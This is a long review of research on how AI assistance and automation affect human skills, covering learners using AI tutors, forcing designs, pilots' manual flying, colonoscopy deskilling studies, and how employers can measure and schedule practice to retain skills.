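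After every problem, some of those with the assistant also received a short feedback message that described how they had used the AI, explained what that meant for their practice and suggested something to notice about their understanding. It did not tell them to ask for less help. Others were rewarded for effort, earning ten points for a correct answer if they had asked for no more than guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result and one for the complete answer. Another group received both the feedback and the reward.

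| Condition | Problems on which people asked for the answer | Score on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant with reward | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant with both | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that a person would ask for the answer to a given problem (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.00). It raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half (odds ratio 1.51, interval 0.98 to 2.33). The two groups with feedback scored between five and six percentage points higher than the two groups that had the assistant without feedback. The reward had no significant effect on requests for answers or on test scores.

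The evidence for feedback is promising but weak. Both results are statistically significant only because the researchers chose in advance to test for an effect in one direction, and both would narrowly miss the usual threshold in the more common two-sided test. People who received feedback also did no better than people without AI, so the feedback at most offset a loss from using AI.

Feedback seems to have interrupted the habit of asking for answers. About the same proportion of people asked for at least one answer with feedback as without it. But after asking for one answer, people without feedback asked for the next one in 70% of cases, compared with 56% for people with feedback. Feedback did not make people significantly better at predicting their test scores, so it may have worked as a reminder without giving them a more accurate view of their ability.

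The reward made people use the assistant less overall but didn't raise their test scores. A manager who sets a target for using less AI could get the same result. People may also have asked for less guidance, even though asking for it would not have lost them points, but that drop was not statistically significant. The points had no cash value, and a larger or better-aimed reward might work differently.

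Compared with no AI, the assistant alone lowered test scores by only three percentage points. This was not statistically significant, although the data are also consistent with substantial harm. Only 39% of the people in that group ever asked for a complete answer, whereas 61% in the experiment by Liu and colleagues used the AI mainly for answers. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask explicitly for one put some people off. They had also told participants about the unaided test beforehand, while Liu and colleagues removed the AI without warning. An employer can easily set the assistant to offer guidance first and tell people when they will have to work alone.

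Maier and colleagues recommend placing buttons such as "Check my attempt" and "Explain this step" beside an exercise. They also imagine an assistant that gives feedback during everyday use, for example by telling a student that it has solved five problems of the same kind for them that week and which step they have not practised. This requires the assistant to keep a record of what each person finds difficult. At work, such a record raises the same surveillance concerns as planting errors to test reviewers, so it should belong to the learner unless there is a good reason to share it.

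### Thinking before seeing the advice

Other designs, called cognitive forcing functions, make people think before or while they consider the AI's suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them online with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replaced it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

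In one forcing design, people made their own choice before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change it. In another, they had to click a button to see the suggestion, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. For comparison, other participants either worked without AI or saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a note of how confident the AI was.

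| Correct choice of ingredient to remove | All questions | Questions on which the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing design did much better than people who only saw an explanation, but far worse than people who had no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

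Across all the questions, people did almost equally well with the forcing designs and with explanations. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, and forcing helped on those, so it must have made people slightly less accurate on the rest. The averages imply about 67% correct when the AI was right, against 72% with explanations. On these figures, forcing would gain 19 correct answers for every 100 wrong suggestions and lose five for every 100 right ones, so it would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about one time in five. The loss of five is too uncertain to rely on, and some mistakes matter far more than others. Still, an employer should keep these designs for decisions where accepting a wrong suggestion would be especially harmful.

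The forcing designs left people slightly less satisfied. People rated them as more complex than the explanations (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale) and were slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 against 3.78), though the second difference was not statistically significant. But the people who liked and trusted the system most tended to do worst when it was wrong, so user ratings are a bad way to choose between these designs.

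The benefit may also be uneven. Buçinca and colleagues asked participants how much they enjoyed demanding thought. Forcing helped both high and low scorers pick the right ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong, but only the high scorers became significantly better at the complete task, which included finding the best replacement. Maier and colleagues, citing a 2025 study by Bo, Wan and Anderson, note that designers can reduce reliance on wrong advice but still find it very hard to get people to rely on AI only when they should.

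Buçinca and colleagues measured whether people accepted wrong advice and did not test what they could do later without AI. Deciding first should preserve more skill than waiting 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, because it makes people do the whole task, while people who wait can think about something else. An experiment could test this. Deciding first also gives employers a record of unaided performance, which they can compare with the AI's suggestion and the eventual outcome.

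### When AI leaves people better at the task

Some studies have found that people learn more with AI than without it. In *Learning not cheating* (2025), Lira, Rogers and colleagues concluded that AI can improve learning, and suggest that it does so by giving people good examples, tailored to them, when they need them. Members of the public asked for the study predicted that people who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool would learn less than people who practised without it.

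That explanation fits writing better than arithmetic. People can see much of what makes a letter good by reading it, so studying one can teach them how to write the next, but they can't learn how to subtract fractions from the answer 1/2. A finished product may therefore teach people when they can see the method in it and then have to produce another without help.

AI can also teach people more than a class does. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* describes a trial in which fewer than 200 undergraduates learned more than twice as much with an AI tutor in their rooms as in their usual class, and in less time. The trial did not compare the tutor with practising alone, and Harvard physics students may be unusually good at teaching themselves.

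*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) provides some evidence about experts over a longer period. It studied professional players of the board game Go after DeepMind's program AlphaGo had shown that a computer could beat the best of them. The players' decisions improved only when open-source programs let them study the AI's reasoning. A comparison with professionals whose military service had kept them from using these programs supported that conclusion.

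Competition rules forbid help from a computer, so these players regularly test what they can do alone and find out quickly if their training has not worked. Most office workers lack this advantage, and someone who uses an assistant for every report never gets such a test. An employer could imitate this by having people do some real tasks alone before using the AI to review their work.

### How far the evidence reaches

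Most of the experiments that found harm lasted 15 to 75 minutes and tested people immediately afterwards. Even in the Turkish school, where the sessions were spread over a semester, each exam came straight after practice. These experiments don't show whether the loss disappears overnight or grows over years of daily use.

The participants were also mostly learners or online volunteers. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a gap between the two main kinds of evidence. Controlled experiments measure learning, but mainly in students and novices. Records of how people use AI at work come mostly from skilled workers, and do not show what those workers are learning. The paper points out that one person can be both a skilled worker and a learner, as the developers were when they used their experience of Python to learn Trio.

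For that reason, the results should apply best to workers who are learning something new, including experts who change tools or move to another field. They are much weaker evidence about experts who use AI for familiar tasks. A surgeon or programmer with 20 years' experience may lose little by handing a routine step to AI, or may lose skill too slowly for a one-hour experiment to detect. Finding out which is true would require tests of experienced professionals.

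AI assistance does not reliably harm learning either. Maier and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of programming studies in which generative AI made people more productive while they used it but had no significant average effect on learning. One would expect an average near zero if some people used the AI to understand their work and others used it to avoid the work, so the average does not show that any particular use is harmless.

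### Choosing a design

Designers should first ask whether the organisation needs the person to keep or acquire the skill. If it does not, withholding the answer only wastes time. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar approach for medical training. It sorts tasks into four groups: those the AI does outright, those it does alongside an already skilled person, those where it supports a learner who still does the reasoning, and those that learners should do only with a human expert. The proposal has no experimental results behind it. One weakness is that it gives the AI tasks the learner knows nothing about, so somebody else has to check the result, and the learner may never acquire the skill.

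Learners can misjudge how well they are doing, so they are poorly placed to choose an AI assistant's settings themselves. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 157 first-year medical students in which at least 95% overestimated how well they had done with simulated patients. A supervisor should therefore choose the settings for beginners and give them more choice once they have shown what they can do without the AI.

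| Task | Suitable design | Cost in speed and effort | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work whose skill the organisation has let go | Give the complete answer at once | None | Nobody needs the practice |
| Exercises in a basic skill | Give hints based on checked solutions and common mistakes | Staff must prepare each exercise, and some learners will look for the answer elsewhere | A large school experiment found no harm and no gain |
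| Everyday work by someone still learning it | Offer guidance first, give the answer on request, and add feedback on what the person hands over | A short message to read after each task | One brief online experiment found a modest benefit |
| Programming with an unfamiliar tool | Explain concepts and let the person write the code | About 13% more time than full delegation | Four people who delegated and seven who asked about concepts, none assigned at random |
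| Letters and similar writing | Let the person write a draft, show an improved version, then have them write the next one alone | Time to write the draft and study the revision | An inference from a study of cover letters, which concluded that AI can help people learn |
| Decisions in which a wrong suggestion could do serious harm | Show advice only after the person has recorded a decision | The full time for an unaided decision, plus time to compare | People accepted fewer wrong suggestions, but nobody tested their later skill |
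| Emergencies | Show advice at once and have people practise without it at other times | No delay in the emergency, but paid time for practice | An inference from how little time a takeover allows |

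## Testing whether experienced workers are losing skills

To find out whether experienced staff have lost skills because of automation, an employer has to test them without it. Their everyday results won't reveal a loss, because the machine helps to produce them, and their own opinions of their skills are unreliable. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier research by Gillen in which pilots rated their manual flying more highly than their performance in a simulator justified.

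The employer needs to test workers unaided before the automation arrives and at regular intervals afterward. Changes in workloads and cases can also affect scores, so a similar group without the automation should take the same tests. If scores fall by six points in the automated group and four in the comparison group, the best estimate of the automation's effect is a two-point drop. The tests should cover both thinking and hands-on skills, because people can keep one and lose the other. None of the studies of pilots and doctors below has all of these features, which is a large part of why their results are hard to interpret.

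### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested pilots' handling of the aircraft and their thinking separately. Sixteen airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, spent about five hours on tests in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They flew with different amounts of automation, beside a second pilot who followed orders but gave no advice.

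The 16 pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound, although only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. On the way to the airport, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed on 8% of occasions with the autopilot, 23% by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle, and 15% by hand without the flight director. These differences could be due to chance. The only clear difference came when pilots broke off a landing and climbed away. They made speed errors on 12 of 32 occasions with the flight director and two of 32 without it, so the flight director's partial help did not make this busy moment easier.

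The pilots had more trouble keeping track of the flight without the navigation computer. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune a radio beacon, and 15 could fly to it, so nearly all still knew how to use the equipment. But only one pilot made no errors. Seven misjudged where to break off the landing by at least two nautical miles, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

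The experimenters also secretly disabled the system that reports instrument faults, then introduced three.

| Fault | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Strayed from altitude or heading, or neared a stall | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| One heading display was wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| All speed displays were wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

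The third fault resembles the one the Air France crew faced. Fifteen pilots followed the false speed until the stall warning went off, and eight of them set it off at least four times. Almost all the pilots noticed the problem, so they would have received full marks on a test that scored only whether they noticed it.

Pilots whose minds wandered more often made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their thinking skills by actively following the flight while the computer navigates. The correlations could also arise because weaker navigators find it harder to stay engaged.

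Nobody had given these pilots the same tests before they moved to automated aircraft, which makes it hard to tell whether they had lost skills or never had them. All 16 reported considerable early training in radio navigation, so they probably had lost some of that skill. It is less clear that they had become worse at diagnosing faults. Only seven had ever practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training, and those seven performed no better than the rest, so some of the pilots may never have been good at it.

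*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) reported less reassuring results for hand-flying. In the study, 126 randomly selected captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets flew an approach by hand using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less precisely. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience or time since flight school did.

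In the earlier report, Haslbeck and colleagues compared 27 long-haul captains, who had averaged 3.4 landings in the past 30 days, with 30 short-haul first officers, who had averaged 16.6. The captains typically strayed more than twice as far from the radio beam that guides a landing, both sideways and vertically. Seven captains and two first officers exceeded the limits for a licensing test. The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft, so practice may not explain the whole difference. The larger study included both ranks in both fleets, which helps separate the effects of rank and fleet.

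The two teams' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Casner and colleagues counted an error only when a pilot strayed by more than 10 knots or 300 feet, or when the course needle reached the end of its scale. A captain could stray twice as far from the beam as a first officer without making any of these errors. Casner's team also had no comparison group of well-practised pilots, and its pilots were volunteers, who Haslbeck and colleagues suspect tend to be more skilled. Both results are consistent with hand-flying that becomes less precise but usually stays safe. They still differ on how serious the loss is, because a quarter of Haslbeck's long-haul captains exceeded a licensing limit. Haslbeck's teams measured only how precisely pilots followed the beam, so their results do not show whether pilots lose thinking skills, which was Casner's main concern.

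### Accountants who lost their software

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, who looked at accountants who had used an automated, non-AI accounting system for more than a decade. By the time the accountants lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

This group's experience shows that people who have done a job for years may no longer be able to do the parts a machine has taken over. One group is not enough to show how common such losses are or how soon they begin. An employer can check for the same problem while the software is still running by asking a few accountants to complete a past month's work by hand and comparing the result with the records. It should also note who did each task before the software arrived, because anyone who joined later may never have learned it.

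### The colonoscopy study

The most discussed evidence about experienced professionals and AI comes from colonoscopy. In this examination, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. A higher rate is associated with better prevention of bowel cancer.

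*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from roughly the three months before the AI arrived with those from roughly the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived, while the doctors were getting used to it.

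The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before they had the AI and in 145 of 648 unaided examinations (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89).

| Centre | Before AI | After AI arrived, examinations without it | Change in percentage points |
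|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) | −3.8 |

The rate fell at every centre, but most at the two that had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good period tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Without Centre 3, the fall would be 4.5 points and would no longer be statistically significant (p = 0.09). Much of the result therefore depends on that centre, though this is no reason to exclude it. The fall was also larger among the five women, whose combined rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the 14 men, whose combined rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%.

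### Other explanations for the fall

The patients in the later period were slightly younger and included more men and more people who had sedation. Budzyń and colleagues argue that more men and more sedation should have raised the detection rate, which makes the fall more striking. But the younger ages should have lowered it, and the adjustment for age only separated people under 60 from the rest. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks that unmeasured differences probably remain.

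Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the study. This let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that a heavier workload could explain the fall. The workload may have grown by less than this increase, since some of these examinations probably replaced screening that the study did not count. Patients from the waiting lists may also differ from earlier patients.

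Withdrawal times would help settle the question. An endoscopist inspects the bowel while slowly withdrawing the camera, and a doctor who hurries will see less. The researchers had no data on these times, so they could not tell whether the doctors had sped up.

The results with AI are another reason for doubt. With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, down from 28.4% before it was introduced, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the rate by about eight percentage points, so one would expect a higher rate with AI than before if nothing else had changed. Perhaps the AI helped less at these centres, the doctors searched less carefully even when it was on, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

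*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports another objection, that the secondary outcomes did not fall significantly. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about 20%. The detection rate fell by a similar proportion, so the lack of statistical significance is weak evidence that nothing changed. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, was almost the same, at 0.062 and 0.063 per examination. This is more reassuring, but there were only about 50 in the first period and 40 in the second. The doctors might also have missed more small growths while still finding the large ones.

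Even if the AI caused the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely explanation, because the doctors still did about four-fifths as many unaided examinations in the second period as in the first. Osmani doubted that doctors with so much experience could lose a skill in three months and suggested that they may have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was marking growths. Doctors who get used to waiting for the marks may keep searching that way when the AI is off, which would be closer to complacency than to deskilling.

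In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may instead shift their effort to other parts of the examination, such as exposing more of the bowel. They consider this harmless if hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The Polish study did not measure those other parts, so it cannot show whether doctors shifted their effort.

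In a reply to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real. They agreed that the loss might be greater for sessile serrated lesions, another kind of growth that is harder to detect and was not counted in the study's detection rate. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) likewise treats evidence from single before-and-after studies as a signal to investigate.

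Budzyń and colleagues also suggested that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had become worse at unaided examinations. A large American study makes it unlikely that this decline explains the whole benefit. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 veterans' health facilities randomly selected to receive AI with 97 control facilities. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that AI significantly increased detection. The control doctors worked at separate facilities, so they were not switching between days with and without the AI.

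### Studies that found no loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

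| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). From a starting rate of 28.3%, that interval runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. The data are evidence against a fall as large as the Polish one, but a smaller fall is still possible.

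Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may have been temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. The Norwegian study left out polyps under 5 millimetres, which are perhaps the easiest to miss. The AI made no significant difference to the experienced doctors' results while they were using it, so they may have relied on it too little to be affected when it was removed. The study also had no comparison group without AI, so ordinary learning over time could have hidden a loss of skill, especially among the less experienced doctors.

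The less experienced group also performed too few examinations. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that they needed 688 per phase in each group to detect a change from 30% to 35%, but the standard formula for comparing two separate sets of patients gives about 1,380. The less experienced group performed only 678 in the first phase and 476 in the last.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a Japanese centre that had AI in half its examination rooms for three years. They analysed 4,712 matched patients and found no decline in unaided detection. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas before the AI was introduced improved. Like the Polish doctors, the doctors at this centre worked both with and without AI during the same period, so Pedersen's explanation does not account for the difference in results. *Long-term learning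 and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, points out that the study covered only one centre and that its authors included developers of the AI system.

The Japanese results also show why an assessor should measure more than one outcome. A hospital that tracked only the adenoma detection rate would have missed that doctors found more invasive cancers without AI (31) than with it (16). Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed this difference and suggested that the AI's marks might draw attention to trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team answered that these numbers were small and that unmeasured differences between the patients were a more likely cause.

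### How many examinations it takes to detect a fall

A study has 80% power if it would detect a real change of a given size four times out of five. For two detection rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the usual 5% significance level, the number of examinations needed in each period is approximately

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², calculated from unrounded values, where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. For a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, the part in square brackets is 0.377 and the squared difference is 0.0036, which gives about 820 examinations in each period.

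The Polish doctors averaged about 42 examinations each in the three months before the AI was introduced. The table shows how long it would take to collect enough examinations at that pace, assuming a starting rate of 28.4%.

| Fall in detection rate | Examinations needed per period | Time per period for one doctor | Time per period for 19 doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 280 | 1.7 years | 1 month |
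| 6 points | 820 | 4.9 years | 3 months |
| 5 points | 1,200 | 7 years | 4.5 months |
| 3 points | 3,400 | 20 years | 13 months |

A single doctor's quarterly figures therefore cannot show a fall of this size. If a doctor does 42 examinations in one quarter and 34 in another, their rate has about a 28% chance of appearing to fall by six points or more even when their ability has not changed. If their true rate has fallen by six points, the difference has only about a 9% chance of being statistically significant.

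In an interview published by The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk advised doctors to monitor their own detection rates with and without AI, to identify changes early. This is sensible, but a doctor will need years of figures to detect anything but a very large change. In the same article, the gastroenterologist Rajiv Bhuta estimated that his rate could vary by eight percentage points or more by chance in a small set of examinations.

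The figure of 820 is also a minimum, because it assumes that the patients are similar and that every examination is independent. If some doctors decline much more than others, a study needs more doctors as well as more examinations. Adding a comparison group raises the total further. To detect a six-point difference between the changes in two groups, each group needs roughly 1,640 examinations in each period, or about 6,600 in all.

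### What an employer can measure instead

A hospital network that plans to introduce AI everywhere can start with half of its sites, chosen at random. The other sites serve as a comparison group until they get AI too. The network should combine the doctors' results, and record examinations with and without AI separately, as van de Sande and colleagues recommend. It should also record withdrawal times and patients' ages and reasons for examination, so it can check the explanations the Polish researchers couldn't rule out.

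To assess one person, an employer can use recorded cases with known answers. In ordinary colonoscopies, doctors find no adenoma in most patients, and nobody knows how many they missed. If every video clip in a set contains a growth, each one tests whether the doctor can spot it. For a doctor who spots 80% of the growths at first, a fall by the same proportion as in Poland would reduce this to 63%. By the formula, detecting that fall would take about 110 clips per test, compared with 820 examinations. The test also doesn't require any patient to go without AI.

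The clips should be new each time but equally difficult. Half the doctors can take set A first and the other half set B, in case one set is harder. Clips test only whether doctors recognise what is on the screen, so someone should also review recordings of real examinations to see how well the doctors expose the bowel. Doctors may also try harder in a test than in everyday work, so the hospital still needs the combined results from real patients.

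A graded score can show more than a pass or a fail. In the comparison of 57 pilots, seven of 27 captains and two of 30 first officers exceeded the licensing limits, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.07 by Fisher's exact test). When Haslbeck and colleagues measured how far the same pilots strayed from the beam, the difference between the two groups was much clearer (p < 0.001). An employer could also record how many minutes an accountant takes and how large the errors are.

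Testing the same people before and after also helps, because each person serves as their own comparison. If the average score falls by half the standard deviation of individual changes, testing about 34 people gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall. With a team of 12, the average fall would have to be about 0.9 standard deviations for the same chance, so a small employer can expect to detect only large losses.

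The assessor can test thinking by giving people a realistic case with a hidden fault and no alarm, as Casner and colleagues did. An accountant might receive accounts in which the software has entered one invoice twice. The assessor would score separately whether the accountant noticed a problem, checked it against another source, found the cause and corrected it. Unlike an overall mark, a low score on one step shows what the person needs to practise.

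For continuous monitoring, an employer can use a cumulative chart, as the Japanese study did. With a target rate of 28%, the line rises by 0.72 for each examination in which the doctor finds an adenoma and falls by 0.28 for each in which they don't. If the true rate is 28%, the line fluctuates around zero. If the rate drops to 22%, the line falls by an average of six per 100 examinations. Chance alone typically moves it by about 4.5 over 100 examinations and nine over 400, so the drop becomes clear only after several hundred. No chart can remove the effect of chance from a small number of cases, although the editorial on the Japanese study calls the method independent of sample size.

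Many employers have already automated and have no earlier measure of their workers' skills. They can still compare their staff with people who regularly do the task by hand, as Haslbeck and Hoermann did with long-haul and short-haul pilots, if the groups are otherwise similar. Testing staff now can't show how much skill they have already lost, but it will provide a baseline for measuring any further decline.

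If unaided scores fall, the employer should find out whether people have lost the skill or stopped using it. The employer can repeat the test with a clear instruction, such as to search the whole screen without waiting for the AI's marks. If scores recover immediately, the problem is probably attention or habit, and changing the working procedure may be enough. Otherwise, people probably need practice.

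## Scheduling practice so that skills last

People need practice to keep a skill or to regain one they have lost through lack of use. How often they need it depends on how quickly they forget the task. Research gives only a rough guide to this, so employers have to choose a starting interval and adjust it as they see results.

### What governs forgetting

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 results from studies in which people learned a task, stopped practising it for a time and then took a test. Most of the results came from laboratories. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) repeated the analysis with studies from the same period, but included only skills that involve movement. The table gives the average loss in standard deviations, with the number of results in brackets.

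| Time without practice | Arthur and colleagues, all skills | Tatel, movement skills scored for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | No loss (3) | Included in the next row |
| Up to a week | 1.01 (89) | 0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | 1.52 (13) | 0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | 0.93 (19) | 0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | 0.65 (33) | 0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | 1.39 (7) | 0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | 1.03 (11) | 1.12 (6) |
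| More than a year | 1.27 (3) | 2.51 (7) |

A loss of one standard deviation drops an average performer to about the 16th percentile of the original scores. The losses don't grow steadily from row to row, partly because each row covers different tasks and some rows contain very few results. The two analyses differ sharply in the first week, where each has about 90 results. This may be because knowledge fades within days while movement skills hold up, but the analyses also drew on different studies.

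Tatel then analysed a much larger collection that included recent medical research. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without regular use, and speed by 0.06. According to the published version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), people lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after about 6.5 months, and half of the speed after about 13 months. But time without use explained only about 14% of the variation in the accuracy results. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which pooled 111 results relevant to workplaces, found an average loss of 0.38 and no clear linear relationship with time. An employer therefore can't use any of these averages to set a date for practice.

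How well people first learned the task also matters. Overlearning means continuing to practise after reaching the required standard. If a trainee needs ten attempts to get a procedure right, five more attempts are 50% overlearning. Earlier reviews considered overlearning the most important influence on how long a skill lasts. Arthur and colleagues found that it made little difference, but they had overlearning data for only 30 of their results, and the amounts varied little. Extra practice at the start is still worth trying when later sessions will be expensive. Feedback during initial training also helps people keep a complex skill, according to Ruhr University Bochum (2022).

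Arthur and colleagues found a larger average loss of skill for mental tasks (1.15) than for physical ones (0.75). The evidence conflicts on whether people retain fixed sequences, such as pre-flight checks, better than continuous tasks, such as tracking a target, so this distinction is a poor basis for a schedule. Arthur and colleagues found that they do, but Tatel found no difference for accuracy and the opposite for measures that combined speed and accuracy.

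Practice should also resemble the real event. The average loss was 0.94 when the later test took place in the same conditions as training and 2.07 when the conditions had changed, though the second figure comes from only four results. Arthur and colleagues add that how a training device looks may matter much less than whether people do the same things on it as they do in the job. A plain simulator that requires the same decisions as the job may therefore be better than one that only looks realistic.

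Even occasional use seems to help people retain a skill. In Tatel's analysis, accuracy declined more slowly when people had a few chances to perform the task between training and the test. The studies compared also differed in other ways, but the result supports giving people some live practice between formal sessions.

### What a half-hour refresher can do

Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, trained 240 engineering students to start up a simulated waste-water plant. Eighty students learned a fixed sequence of 13 steps, 80 learned a version with added steps that depended on the plant's temperatures, and 80 had to carry out two sequences at once. A week after two hours of training, three-quarters of the students did a refresher of about 30 minutes. In the third week, everyone started up the plant without help. The table shows how many of the possible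 mistakes they made.

| Refresher | Fixed sequence | Steps that depended on temperature | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four start-ups, with the manual available | 26% | 35% | 35% |
| One start-up as a test | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Written exercises about the procedure | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |

Students who practised made the fewest mistakes in all three versions, but their lead over students who took the test was statistically significant only in the second. They also did the procedure four times, while the test group did it only once, so the extra repetition may explain the lead.

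The effect on output could be large. In the version with two sequences, students without a refresher produced an average of 44 litres of purified gas, down from 490 in training, while those who practised produced 294, down from 435. These figures exaggerate the loss, because the training score was each student's best of four attempts and the later score was a first attempt. Even so, people can lose much of their skill at a start-up procedure within two weeks of learning it.

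The same two researchers compared four refreshers in 2014, in two experiments with 68 people each on a similar simulated task. Practising the procedure and demonstrating it both preserved the skill, though demonstrating it took more mental effort. Written rehearsal and a knowledge test preserved people's knowledge of the procedure, but their skill in carrying it out declined moderately. An employer who only asks staff to list the steps could therefore miss a decline in their skill.

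All these people were novices, so experienced staff may forget more slowly. Frank and Kluge cite a theory that a learned skill stays in memory and only becomes harder to retrieve. If so, a short refresher could restore a skill that took much longer to learn.

### Choosing how people practise

Employers have five main ways to provide practice. The table starts with the ones closest to the real job.

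| Method | What it preserves | Cost | Risk to the public or the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live manual work on ordinary days | The whole task, in current conditions | Slower work, and often a second person to watch | A mistake can do real harm |
| Rotation into a job that people still do by hand | The whole task, through daily repetition | Training for the second job, and cover for the first | Mistakes are more likely just after a change of job |
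| Simulator sessions | Responses to rare or dangerous events | Equipment, instructors and paid time | None during the session, but a poor simulator can teach bad habits |
| Mental rehearsal | Knowledge of the steps and their order | A few minutes | None directly, but people may overestimate what they can do |
| Short tests | Recall of whatever the test covers | Writing and marking new tests | None directly, but people may learn only what the test covers |

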